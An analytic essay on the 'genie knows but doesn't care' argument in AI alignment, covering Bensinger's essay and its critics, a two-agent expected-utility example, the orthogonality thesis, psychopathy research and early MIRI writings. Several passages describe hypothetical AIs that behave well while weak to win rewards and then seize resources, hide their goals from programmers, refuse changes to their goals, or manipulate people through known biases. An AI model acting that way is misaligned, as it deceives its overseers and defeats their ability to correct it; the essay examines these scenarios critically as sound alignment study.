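Another commenter found a weaker spot in the essay. He said that no machine would count as generally intelligent unless it could understand language, so engineers would have to deal with meaning whatever they did about safety. Bensinger called this "a problem of sequence". A superintelligence would certainly understand language, but by then it would be late to start working on safety. The commenter answered, "Then solve semantics in a seed." Yudkowsky then asked the commenter to continue the discussion on Bensinger's blog.

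That short answer deserved more attention. If a machine understood people well while it was still weak, its programmers could use that understanding to write its goals, or at least to test them. They would still have to connect the understanding to the machine's choices, but they wouldn't be as ignorant as Bensinger assumes in the first stage of his account.

### Two agents with the same beliefs

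An invented example shows why he didn't expect understanding to correct a bad goal. Two agents must choose between the dopamine drip and ordinary help, such as better medicine and housing. Both estimate a 99% chance that their programmers would reject the drip and are certain that the programmers would accept ordinary help.

Agent 1 scores outcomes by measured pleasure. The drip gets 100 points and ordinary help gets 60. Agent 2 scores outcomes by what its programmers meant. It also gives ordinary help 60 points, but it gives the drip 100 only if they would welcome it and 0 if they would reject it. Agent 2's expected score for the drip is therefore

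EU(drip) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.

| | Drip, if the probability of rejection is 0.99 | Drip, if the probability of rejection is 1 | Ordinary help | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | Drip |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 60 | Ordinary help |

The agents choose differently although they agree about every fact. Raising the probability that the programmers would reject the drip from 0.99 to 1 would not change Agent 1's choice, because its scoring ignores the programmers' wishes. Agent 2 does respond to evidence about those wishes. If it learned that the probability of rejection was below 0.4, the drip would score more than 60 and Agent 2 would choose it.

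Now suppose that Agent 1 can rewrite itself as Agent 2. It has to judge this change by its current scoring rule. If it stays as it is, it will install the drip and get 100 points. If it becomes Agent 2, it will provide ordinary help, which is worth only 60 by Agent 1's rule, so it refuses the change as a loss of 40 points. Agent 2 would also refuse to become Agent 1, because by its own rule its expected score would fall from 60 to 1.

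While the programmers can still interfere, Agent 1 does have a use for knowing what they want. Suppose they have a probability *q* of stopping the drip, and Agent 1 gets nothing if they succeed. The drip's expected score is then 100 × (1 − *q*), which is below 60 whenever *q* is above 0.4. In that case both agents provide ordinary help, and a programmer couldn't tell them apart from their behavior alone.

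A comment under the essay describes a machine whose programmers press a reward button whenever it behaves morally. While the machine is weak, it behaves morally so that they will press the button. As it becomes cleverer, it gains a reason to assure them that the rewards have made it truly moral. Once it can overpower them, it turns all the available matter into reward-button circuitry.

None of this shows that anyone would build Agent 1, since the example simply stipulates its scoring rule.

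### Why capability might arrive first

Bensinger gave three reasons for expecting people to build a powerful AI before they knew how to make one friendly. The simplest was inertia. Far more researchers were working on general AI than on Friendly AI, and they might never all see at the same time that they should switch.

Bensinger also argued that intelligence is useful for nearly every goal, while friendliness is useful for hardly any. Short-sighted developers would therefore find intelligence more attractive, and a machine with slightly defective goals would be more likely to keep its intelligence than its friendliness as it revised itself. One commenter objected that cooperation is often useful, citing Peter Kropotkin and Lynn Margulis, who wrote about its importance in nature. Bensinger replied that Friendly AI has to meet a much higher standard. People cooperate without being Friendly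 in his sense, and he thought that almost any human with unlimited power would make the world vastly worse.

His remaining reason was that engineers can approach intelligence by small steps. Even if the first version is clumsy, a program slightly better than people at improving AI can improve itself, and the improved version can do the same. He didn't think goodness builds on itself in this way. He thought a half-good machine that edited its own moral motives would be at least as likely to move toward 40 percent goodness as toward 60 percent.

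He explained the difference more clearly in the comments. If a machine has a false belief about the world, "reality will bite back", because its predictions will fail and give it a reason to correct itself. But a machine with a bad goal may achieve that goal without getting any feedback that the goal is wrong. Its makers can provide that feedback by correcting bad behavior, but only while they can recognize it and can still intervene.

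Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of MIRI, drew the opposite lesson from the history of software. He argued that each generation of programs had been better than the last at understanding what people mean and doing it. He asked when a program would become superhumanly good at understanding people yet catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing what they wanted.

In reply, a commenter described a program that controls a tennis racket. It calculates the ball's path perfectly, but a wrong instruction makes it always move the racket out of the way. Improving its physics would only make it better at missing. The example clearly separates skill from purpose, but it also helps Kruel, since anyone who watched the program play would notice the fault at once and fix it. Bensinger's argument needs a fault that stays hidden during testing, or a machine that improves too quickly for anyone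 to fix it.

Kruel also argued that the two kinds of fault would appear together. He borrowed an example from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had proposed testing general intelligence by sending a robot to university as a student. Kruel claimed that stopping such a robot from strangling its classmates is no harder than stopping it from jumping out of a fourth-floor window. In his view, a team that couldn't foresee the strangling wouldn't foresee the jump either, and its robot would soon be destroyed.

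Bensinger replied that projects can fail in intelligence or in friendliness, and that either failure can come early or late. Kruel's robot fails early, when engineers can see the problem. Bensinger was more worried about a machine that stays intelligent but whose friendliness fails late. It might lose its original values while rewriting itself, or small flaws it had all along might do serious damage only once it became powerful.

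Kruel thought that an unfriendly seed AI wouldn't be smart enough to hide its unfriendliness. But another commenter pointed out that a machine can appear friendly without intending to deceive anyone. If it has little power, it may look harmless because it has had no opportunity to do harm.

### What the argument takes for granted

Bensinger's argument makes several assumptions, including that programmers would write a superintelligence's goal as code and keep that goal separate from the system's knowledge. If developers train a system on examples instead, there may be no line of code stating the goal for them to get wrong. The system might still end up with a bad goal, but the essay doesn't explain how. The pessimists no longer rely on this assumption. The episode notes for MIRI researcher Nate Soares's appearance on Clearer Thinking, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), describe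 AI systems as "grown" rather than "crafted".

The essay also assumes a fast rise from seed to superintelligence. If this takes a few days, the programmers have one chance to choose the right goals, but if it takes years, they can study many intermediate machines and ask them for help. A commenter proposed doing this with an AI that cares roughly about its users' intentions and improves slowly enough to remain under control. Bensinger saw a dilemma, because a weak AI would be safe to consult but might not know the answer, while a strong one might know it but would be dangerous.

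The dilemma is less severe if people can check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. In a related exchange, one commenter said that anybody who could trust an AI's instructions for building a Friendly AI must already have a Friendly AI. Another replied that people needn't trust the instructions if they can verify them. This often works in mathematics, where checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Verifying goals would be harder, because there is no agreed test of whether a set of goals would remain good if a superintelligence pursued them.

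The answer also assumes that goals stay the same while understanding grows. Agent 1 can protect its scoring rule because the rule is explicit and Agent 1 can predict what would happen under a different one. In a system like Loosemore's swarm, where motives and concepts aren't separate, learning might change both. Bensinger's own worry that machines could lose their values while rewriting themselves also counts against the assumption, because a seed AI that can't reliably preserve good goals can't reliably preserve bad ones either.

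Finally, the essay treats friendliness as "an all-or-nothing target". Bensinger softened this almost immediately, when a commenter asked about approximations. He said that a "decently fun world" would still be pretty good, even if a much better one was possible. He added that the present world isn't so bad that everyone would be better off dead, so a machine could in principle create at least a tolerable one. He still thought futures with any real value were a very small target.

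A target can be small without being all-or-nothing. If a machine can come close and still produce a good world, its makers need only get its goals roughly right, and the half-good machine is much less alarming. The idea of a small target has lasted better than that of handwritten goals. In *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, the podcast host Rutt lists "goodness as a narrow target" among the subjects he and Soares discussed from Soares's book with Yudkowsky.

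### "Might not care" and "will not care"

The two agents are enough to show that a superintelligence might not care what its makers meant. To show that it will not care, and that disaster will follow, Bensinger would also need to show that developers will give the machine a wrong goal, that they will fail to correct it in time, and that the error will be large enough to ruin the outcome. These are predictions about engineering, and reasonable people can give them very different probabilities. If each is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is about 73 percent, but it falls to 12.5 percent if each is 50 percent likely.

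Bensinger often wrote as though he had established the stronger claim. In the essay he called unfriendly AI "the default expectation" if research continued as it was going. In the comments he went further and said that if people built a self-improving machine of the kind he described, we should currently expect it to cause human extinction. His three reasons make it plausible that capability will arrive first, but they don't justify that much confidence.

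Kruel pointed out to Bensinger that nobody would pick an AI at random from all possible minds, and that products which didn't do what people wanted would fail in testing or in the market. Bensinger answered that no one had ever supposed the choice would be random, but that if the development process was too complicated for people to foresee its result, knowing it wasn't random would be of little use. This answer is too dismissive. Developers keep the systems that seem to do what people want and discard many of those that don't, which must affect the goals their systems end up with. Agent 1 could still pass this selection, because it behaves well under supervision, but Kruel had given a reason to expect better odds than a random choice would offer.

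### Bensinger's second thoughts

Bensinger returned to his essay in 2023, during a debate about whether language models had undermined MIRI's earlier arguments. The researcher Matthew Barnett had suggested that the machine in the essay follows its instructions. In his reading, it cares too much about its utility function and maximizes it exactly, against its programmers' intentions.

Bensinger agreed with this reading. He now thought some of the essay's points were false and others "confusingly written". He was particularly surprised by its apparent suggestion that people could write a utility function themselves and give it to an AI. He said that if he had meant the plan would fail even if people could do this, he should have emphasized the "even if" more. He would have agreed in 2013 that a young AI won't share people's values by default, even if it understands them, but as far as he remembered,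 the essay never made that point explicitly.

He also warned against using the essay as evidence of what MIRI believed. Some of its staff had liked the essay, but he had written it soon after he began learning about the subject and before he worked there. He thought he had coined the phrase about the genie but had not originated the idea behind it.

Another commenter complained that if Barnett's reading was correct, the title was "pretty misleading" and should have said "might not" instead of "doesn't". The objection to "doesn't" is fair, since the essay's main argument supports only the weaker wording. The charge that the title is misleading is partly fair. The title is accurate if "care" means caring about what the wisher really meant, which is how Bensinger used the word in the essay. But anyone who knows only the title will probably imagine a genie that understands an order and refuses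 to follow it, whereas the machine he described follows its code exactly.

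## Can a mind grasp a value and not be moved by it?

The genie in Bensinger's title knows what its makers would call good and has no desire to bring it about. Philosophers argued about whether such a mind is possible long before anyone worried about AI. The pessimists say it is, a view that goes back to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or leads a person to choose means that won't achieve the end. Someone who makes neither mistake isn't being unreasonable, even if he prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

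Loosemore's strawberry-picking machine makes the second mistake. A machine that installs the dopamine drip to maximize measured pleasure makes neither.

In the modern version of Hume's view, a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains that defenders of this view often argue from "direction of fit". When a belief doesn't match the world, the person should change the belief, but when a desire doesn't match the world, the person tries to change the world. Elizabeth Anscombe's example was a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, he changes what is in the basket, but if the detective's list doesn't match it, the detective corrects the list.

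The pessimists' formula for expected utility separates beliefs from desires, so any agent that fits it is Humean by definition. Because the formula assumes this separation, it can't show that every possible mind has it.

Hume's opponents, among them Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, think a moral belief can motivate a person by itself or by producing a desire. They point to people who resist a strong temptation and say afterwards that they did so because it was right, without mentioning any desire. Humeans answer that people are poor judges of their own motives. They also ask why two people can both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, yet only one donates. Humeans are probably still the larger group, but neither side has an argument that settles the dispute.

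### The amoralist

A second dispute is about whether a person's own moral judgments necessarily motivate her. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least slightly moved to do it, though other desires may outweigh the motive and depression may cancel it. Externalists think the link is common but not necessary, and that it depends on something else in the person, such as sympathy or a wish to be good.

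Internalists cite the case of a woman who pickets an abortion clinic until a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible. Everyone would expect her to stop picketing, and internalists say this is because her new moral judgment itself changes her motivation. Externalists can also explain the change by supposing that she wanted to do the right thing all along.

The test case is the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgments but is wholly indifferent to them. Internalists reply that he is insincere, or doesn't grasp the concepts, or uses "wrong" only in what R. M. Hare called the inverted-commas sense, like a criminal who tells the judge that what he did was "wrong" in the hope of a shorter sentence. Externalists respond with the case of an aid worker who, after twenty years, still thinks she ought to help the sick and poor but no longer feels moved to. She isn't depressed or lying,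 and she knows what "ought" means. Some internalists now say only that her judgment must be connected to others that did move her, such as her own earlier ones, which concedes that a sane, sincere person can make a moral judgment without being moved by it at the time.

Bensinger's genie is possible even if externalism is false. In the dispute over AI, understanding a value means only knowing what other people value, as when someone uses "good" in what Hare called the inverted-commas sense. An atheist scholar can explain exactly what Leviticus forbids and still eat shrimp. Even the strictest internalist can accept that such a scholar and such a genie could exist, and would deny only that either has made a moral judgment.

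One defence remains for the view that a mind cannot grasp a value without being moved by it. Some philosophers, including McDowell and Margaret Little, tie moral motivation to a complete understanding of a situation, which is part of a wider outlook on how to live. If nobody could have that understanding without the motive, an indifferent mind would eventually misjudge unfamiliar cases and so predict poorly what people value. Among humans, psychopaths are the closest test case for this claim.

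### What psychopaths know

Psychologists use "psychopathy" for a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, guiltlessness, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy. Early studies suggested that psychopaths don't fully understand morality. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) describes the usual test, which asks whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting is wrong even with permission. In a small sample, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths tended to call everything wrong, even when an authority allowed it.

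A prisoner who hopes to look reformed has a reason to condemn everything. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012) reports a version of the test that made 109 inmates choose between the two kinds of wrong, which made it harder to answer strategically. Total psychopathy scores did not predict the inmates' performance, but some individual facets of psychopathy did, as did IQ.

The study whose title is closest to Bensinger's is the Dutch paper *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it toward one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance than with their own hands, and their answers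 did not differ significantly from one another. A separate stress test had raised levels of the hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths. The psychopaths therefore gave normal answers despite having abnormal emotional reactions.

Fourteen people are too few to establish that two groups are the same. The psychopaths approved the harm more often than the others in eight of the eleven dilemmas where it would benefit other people, and a larger sample might have made that difference significant. The question was also "Would you do it?", which asks for a choice rather than a judgment. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students for both a choice and a judgment. Psychopathic traits predicted what the students said they would do, but not what they called acceptable.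 The pessimists would expect this pattern, though the students were only imagining what they would do.

The pooled results are less clear. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy shares under 3 percent of its variation with the first and about 1 percent with the second. Even the larger figure may have little to do with understanding, since the analysis treated sacrificing one person to save several as the unusual choice, and many moral philosophers would make it.

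*Beyond Trolleyology* gives the strongest evidence on the other side. It pools studies that separately measure people's sensitivity to consequences, their sensitivity to moral norms, and their preference for doing nothing. People who scored higher on psychopathy were less sensitive to norms, with a correlation of −0.454, or about a fifth of the variation. The researchers had recruited most of the participants online. One of the studies asked some participants for their own view and others for society's view. If psychopathy affected only caring, high scorers should have reported society's view as accurately as anyone else. The results for norms instead pointed to differences in both understanding and personal standards.

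The gap in understanding may be quite specific. In three studies, Cardinale and Marsh found that psychopathy impaired moral judgments about causing fear but hardly affected those about causing physical harm (*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, 2015). Perhaps people learn some moral facts largely through their own reactions, and those who lack the reactions either learn these facts another way or never learn them.

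Other researchers dispute the claim that psychopaths don't care. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster* summarizes a 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, covering 66 studies and 5,711 people. Of 1,672 reported effects, 89 percent showed no significant link between psychopathy and empathy. This count is a crude measure because small studies often miss real differences, but the studies with more statistical power had an even larger share of null results. However, many of the tests asked people to recognize emotions in faces, which people can do without caring how others feel.

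Patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, provide similar evidence. The philosopher Adina Roskies argued that these patients refute internalism because they reason normally about moral questions but have trouble living by their answers, and lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged material. Her critics suggest that the patients have some motivation, or that they only repeat what others call wrong. Roskies acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive because nobody has yet done the best tests.

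People with weakened concern for others therefore seem to know most moral rules, though with some loss of accuracy. This suggests that understanding values probably does not depend entirely on caring about them. We can infer little about machines from this, since a machine could learn what frightens people from a billion descriptions of fear.

### The orthogonality thesis

The pessimists got their claim about all possible minds from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island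 in the Philippines.

Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom welcomed support from Hume's view but didn't think he needed it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom also imagined a mind so alien that it has nothing we would recognize as a belief or a desire. This suggestion is the weakest of the three, since it's hard to see how anything could plan without one state that represents the world and another that selects outcomes.

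Moral realists, who think there are objective facts about what is good, have a more ambitious objection. They argue that a superintelligence would discover mathematical truths, which nobody can see or touch, so it should discover moral truths too. It would then see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would change its goals. Plato made a similar claim about his philosopher-kings. According to J. L. Mackie, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can be trusted with unchecked power because knowing the Good is enough to make them pursue it.

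Bostrom replied with an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and most people will agree. But the man could be brilliant at planning, and might be very efficient at scheduling his surgery for Tuesdays. According to Bostrom, a superintelligence could likewise lack whatever faculty it would need to fully grasp moral facts and be no less dangerous.

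This reply is partly a matter of definition. If "intelligence" means skill at finding means to ends, it doesn't guarantee good ends. A realist can answer that the machines people worry about could reason about any subject, and that it would be odd if ethics were the only one they couldn't master. *The domain of orthogonality* argues similarly that if moral truths motivate by themselves, that would rule out a large part of Bostrom's range of possible minds.

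The realist's main difficulty is showing that a machine that knew what was good would do it. Hardly any philosophers now think that moral judgment ordinarily overrides every other motive, even among those who think it always brings some motivation. A machine slightly motivated to do good and much more strongly motivated to make paperclips would still make paperclips. Even a machine that followed the moral truth might not do what its makers intended, since they may be wrong about morality. Anyone relying on this argument for safety would have to believe that moral facts exist, that a superintelligence would find them, that they would outweigh its other goals, and that we would like the result.

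The thesis is therefore hard to refute, but it is only a claim about what is possible, not about which goals engineers are likely to produce. Bostrom noted that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy.

### Contraception

The pessimists often point out that people already understand a purpose of this kind and ignore it. Natural selection spread the genes of ancestors who left more surviving offspring, and sexual desire is one of the results. If selection had been a designer, we could say that it "wanted" sex to produce children. Biologists can describe precisely what selection favored, but students who learn this at school still use contraception as adults. Few men who understand genetics try to donate to as many sperm banks as they can, though doing so would be a very effective way to spread their genes.

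Events happened in the same order as in Bensinger's account. Humans had their desires long before Darwin explained in 1859 where they came from, and his explanation gave nobody a reason to want something different.

Couples who use contraception usually haven't reasoned their way out of their desires. They want sex, and perhaps no more children just now, and they have found a way to get what they want. This fits the pessimists' reading better than the opposite lesson a moral realist might draw, that reflection can free a mind from the purposes that shaped it.

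Still, the analogy with natural selection establishes less than its proponents sometimes suggest. Natural selection has no intentions and gives no instructions. The example shows that a mind can know what shaped its desires without taking that as a reason to change them, but it doesn't show what would happen if the mind's goal were an instruction in words that it had to interpret before acting. Human desires also match reproduction fairly well, since most parents love their children and go to great trouble to keep them alive.

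### When the goal is a concept

The best argument in the spirit of Loosemore's doesn't depend on moral facts. If a machine's goal is the statement "maximize human happiness", the machine must use its own concept of happiness to interpret the goal. At first it might confuse happiness with pleasure. As it learns from novels and from people's objections, its concept of happiness will improve, and so will what it pursues, because the goal relies on the same concept. On this view, the machine can't understand happiness perfectly and still pursue a caricature of it.

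Michael Smith, an internalist, argued that externalists must picture a good person as someone who wants to do the right thing, whatever it happens to be. Her motives change whenever her opinion of what is right changes. Smith called this "a fetish or moral vice", arguing that good people care directly about justice and about those they love. Externalists deny that it is a vice. In a machine, this trait would be welcome, because makers who can't list everything they value would like a goal that improves as the machine learns.

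Whether a machine has such a goal depends on a detail of its design. Let *C*ₜ(*s*) be the degree to which the machine, at time *t*, classifies an outcome *s* as happy. Its designers could score outcomes in either of two ways:

U(*s*) = C₀(*s*)  or  Uₜ(*s*) = Cₜ(*s*).

Suppose the early concept scores the drip at 0.9 and ordinary help at 0.6, while the mature concept scores them at 0.1 and 0.7. With the formula on the left, the machine keeps a copy of its early concept as its goal, so it goes on choosing the drip and uses its mature concept only to predict who will object. The copy preserves the caricature, and Hibbard's plan to hard-wire an early recognizer of happiness would have created such a copy. With the formula on the right, the machine switches to ordinary help.

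| What the machine uses as its goal | What better understanding improves | Does it give up the drip? |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy of an early concept | Its plans | No |
| A measured quantity, such as dopamine | Its plans | No |
| Its current concept of happiness | Its plans and its goal | Yes, if the concept moves toward what people meant |
| Whatever its makers meant | Its plans and its goal | Yes, if they would reject it |
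| Thousands of weak constraints, as in Loosemore's swarm | Its plans and perhaps its goal | Only if learning strengthens the right constraints |

Besides sharing a concept, the machine must be willing to let it change. Agent 1 in the previous section refused to change its scoring rule, and Bostrom thought that most agents would have the same reason to protect their final goals. But he added that people want to be able to revise their beliefs about their own goals, often because they don't know exactly what those goals are. If a machine's goal is whatever it classifies as happy today, a new concept threatens that goal, and the machine will try to keep using the old concept. If its goal is happiness itself, about which it may be mistaken, a better concept is useful information. A machine that scores its plans by whatever concept it will have in the future could instead teach itself that everybody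 is already happy.

A word can also have more than one correct meaning. Some philosophers use "happiness" for a surplus of pleasure over pain, and in that sense the drip might make people happy. A machine could understand this sense, the everyday one and the one psychologists measure with questionnaires equally well, and that understanding wouldn't determine which one it pursued. Its makers could add "in the sense we intended", but this helps only if the machine is already disposed to go by their intentions, as Agent 2 in the previous section is.

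For a machine that treats its concept of happiness as open to correction in this way, Loosemore's original argument is much stronger than his critics allowed. The machine would use the same concept to predict and persuade people, so if protests failed to correct a serious mistake in it, the machine would be worse at both. Its makers would still need the corrections to come early, because a machine that gained control of a hospital system while it thought happiness was pleasure could put many people on dopamine drips before it read the novels that would correct its mistake.

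## What had the pessimists put in writing before language models?

A machine whose goal improves along with its understanding is safe only if it learns what people mean before it becomes powerful. It therefore matters both whether the pessimists expected AI to understand human values and when they expected it to. Their writings from 2007 to 2017 bear on four claims, which people often confuse:

1. The comprehension claim is that a superintelligence will understand human values.
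2. The indifference claim is that understanding these values will not make a machine care about them.
3. The early-understanding claim is that AI will understand them well while it is still too weak to be dangerous.
4. The specification claim is that an explicit, usable statement of human values is hard to obtain.

The comprehension claim and the early-understanding claim are the easiest to confuse. The comprehension claim is only that AI will reach roughly an ordinary person's understanding of human values by the time it becomes superintelligent. The early-understanding claim is that AI will reach that level before it first becomes dangerous. AI could become dangerous some time before it is superintelligent, so a writer can assert the comprehension claim without taking a position on early understanding.

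The specification claim can also be true of a machine that understands people perfectly. A wine taster may recognize a good wine every time without being able to write down the rule. A machine's knowledge of human values might likewise be in a form its programmers can't read, or the machine might lie when they ask about it.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that they use a wheelchair and their aged mother is trapped in a burning building. They own an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. The pump has no mind and can't take instructions in English, but it has a scanner and some pattern-matching software. They hold up a photograph of their mother and set the pump to favor outcomes in which she is far from the center of the building. The gas main then explodes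 and hurls her body into the air, which satisfies the setting.

The pump assigns each outcome *s* a probability *r*(*s*) of being undone by a reset. If the outcome would normally have had the probability P(*s*), its new probability is

P′(*s*) = P(*s*) × (1 − *r*(*s*)) / Σ P(*x*) × (1 − *r*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes *x*. In Yudkowsky's example, a fair coin with a 99 percent chance of a reset after heads and a 1 percent chance after tails comes up tails 99 times in 100.

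The same formula explains the explosion. A firefighter might have a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother out, and the gas main a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding. The explosion moves her much farther, so the pump might keep that outcome once in 100 times and keep the rescue only once in a million. Multiplying each event's initial probability by its chance of being kept gives 10⁻⁷ for the explosion and 10⁻⁸ for the rescue. The explosion is now ten times as likely as the rescue, although it began a thousand times less likely.

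Adding a rule against explosions doesn't save her, because she then falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and strongly avoids any future in which the user presses it. This safeguard fails too, because a burning beam flattens the user before he can reach the button.

Yudkowsky then asked what a complete wish would have to cover. Most people would let the family dog die if the rescue required it, but they would prefer to avoid it. They would have to decide whether to save the mother if a beam had crushed her foot, or if saving her meant losing every existing copy of a Bach fugue. He concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

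Yudkowsky made a strong version of the specification claim. He measured the size of a morality by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all of a person's judgments, and thought this length was finite but large. *Complexity of value*, a LessWrong reference article, describes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth wanting for their own sake as "not encodable in one page of Python code".

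A complex thing can still be easy to obtain. A photograph of a crowd contains far more information than a stick figure, but anyone with a camera can take one. The essay gives a good reason to think that nobody will capture human values in a short formula, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn them from many examples.

The essay also doesn't predict that AI will fail to understand people, since the pump isn't an AI and can't understand anything. Yudkowsky made this point in a note he added in May 2024, and the original text supports it. The essay comes closest to the indifference claim near the end, where he wrote that the only safe genie is one that shares all of a person's standards of judgment, so a genie that only knew those standards would not be safe.

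### A remark about English and a paper on complex values

In 2010 a skeptic on LessWrong wrote that a machine might someday understand an English sentence, but that a machine controlling Earth's destiny was hard to believe. Another commenter replied that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder" than understanding a sentence in English, just as Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush. Yudkowsky answered "Well said" and added that he would have to try to remember the line. Matthew Barnett quotes this endorsement in his 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which collects many of MIRI's older statements about values.

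Computers had needed only a few decades to get from playing legal chess to defeating grandmasters, and the commenter doubted that the step from English to control of the Earth would take that long. A gap of ten years would fit this forecast, so the remark allows for a period when an AI understands people and isn't yet dangerous. But anyone who believed the forecast would expect that period to be short and would hesitate to base a safety plan on it.

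Another reader objected that people could once have said the same of chess, which machines had mastered without coming close to controlling the planet. The reply was that understanding requires a much deeper model of the world than playing chess does. Yudkowsky wrote only two short sentences of approval, which are only weak evidence of what he expected.

His 2011 paper on complex value systems was more considered. He reused the burning building example, this time explicitly placing the problem in the agent's utility function. He also described human value as fragile. Soares (2015) later summarized this idea in *The Value Learning Problem*, writing that failure along a single dimension, such as too little respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all the value in a future.

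The fragility of human values is a further assumption that doesn't follow from their complexity. If the worth of a future is the product of ten components, a zero in any of them makes the whole future worthless. If it is their average, the same failure removes only a tenth of the total. People who accept that human values are complex can therefore disagree about how much harm a mistake would do.

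In the abstract of his 2011 paper, Yudkowsky called Friendly AI solvable, "but not simply or trivially so". He objected to simple designs and recommended instead that a machine learn human values in detail and inherit them. He was therefore not assuming that programmers would type in a complete morality by hand.

### Two discussions in 2013

In his September 2013 essay, Bensinger made both the comprehension claim and the indifference claim, and warned that programmers must choose a seed AI's goals before it understands much. Yudkowsky wrote the top comment on the essay, the one about the reward button. He worried that many flawed designs "appear to operate well while the AI is in subhuman mode". As such a machine nears human level, it has a reason to hide its real goal from its programmers.

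A machine can hide its goal only if it already knows what its makers would object to. Yudkowsky was therefore describing an AI that understands people before it becomes superintelligent. But by that stage it is deceiving them, so its understanding cannot help anyone make it safe. The early-understanding claim, by contrast, concerns a machine that people can still question and study without much risk.

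The fullest record of what he expected is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). It transcribes an October 2013 discussion between Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Yudkowsky brought up the smiley-face machine again. Steinhardt and Amodei objected, much as Loosemore had, that a machine with such a brittle picture of the world would never get that far. Yudkowsky answered that the machine "totally understood the difference" between happiness and a smiley face, and that the programmers had made the mistake. They had watched it produce happiness 10,000 times and inferred its goal from its behavior, without being able to see how it worked inside.

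He said that his worries about superintelligence were not about it having an inaccurate model of the world. Like Bensinger, he argued that the world corrects a machine's false beliefs but not its bad goals. He was plainly stating the comprehension and indifference claims to people who were arguing the opposite.

Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky qualified the comprehension claim in a way that people seldom mention. Steinhardt suggested that a superintelligence would form a concept of what a person really wants, if only to predict that person, but that nothing would connect the concept to its actions. Yudkowsky thought it would instead form the concept of whatever makes people say yes, including all the ways of fooling them, because that is the concept it needs for prediction.

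Yudkowsky's example was prospect theory, the finding that people feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips needs to know about this bias to manipulate people, but he saw no reason for it to work out what someone would prefer without the bias. Amodei asked whether there wasn't a natural difference between a crack addict and a person with a fulfilled life. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would model the two people differently, but that nothing would force it to draw the line where we would.

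By the definition of understanding used so far, Yudkowsky's machine still understands, since it could predict every verdict a person would give. But it might lack a ready-made concept of the good that programmers could find and point to. Sometimes it would have to work out the answer, and would do so only if it had a reason to, whereas the genie of Bensinger's title already *knows*.

Yudkowsky made a strong version of the specification claim. He thought superintelligences would be excellent at learning concepts that help them predict events, but would not naturally get moral concepts right. He called getting them right a "very difficult, very deep problem". His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. A machine could know every fact about her brain and still not learn from any failed prediction whether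 to count her as a person.

He called the specification problem deep, but he expected it to take about 10 percent of the work of building a Friendly AI. That work would go into finding the right "meta-utility function", a rule the machine would use to work out what to value from what it learns. The other 90 percent would go into making sure the rest of the machine kept following that rule as it improved itself.

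The conversation also contains Yudkowsky's most direct comments on what weak AI would understand. Steinhardt thought companies would need machines that could learn complicated goals from people, and mentioned programs that watch an expert drive and infer the driver's goals. Yudkowsky asked whether programmers had already labeled the types of road, and said he would be very impressed by a program that formed the concept of slipperiness on its own.

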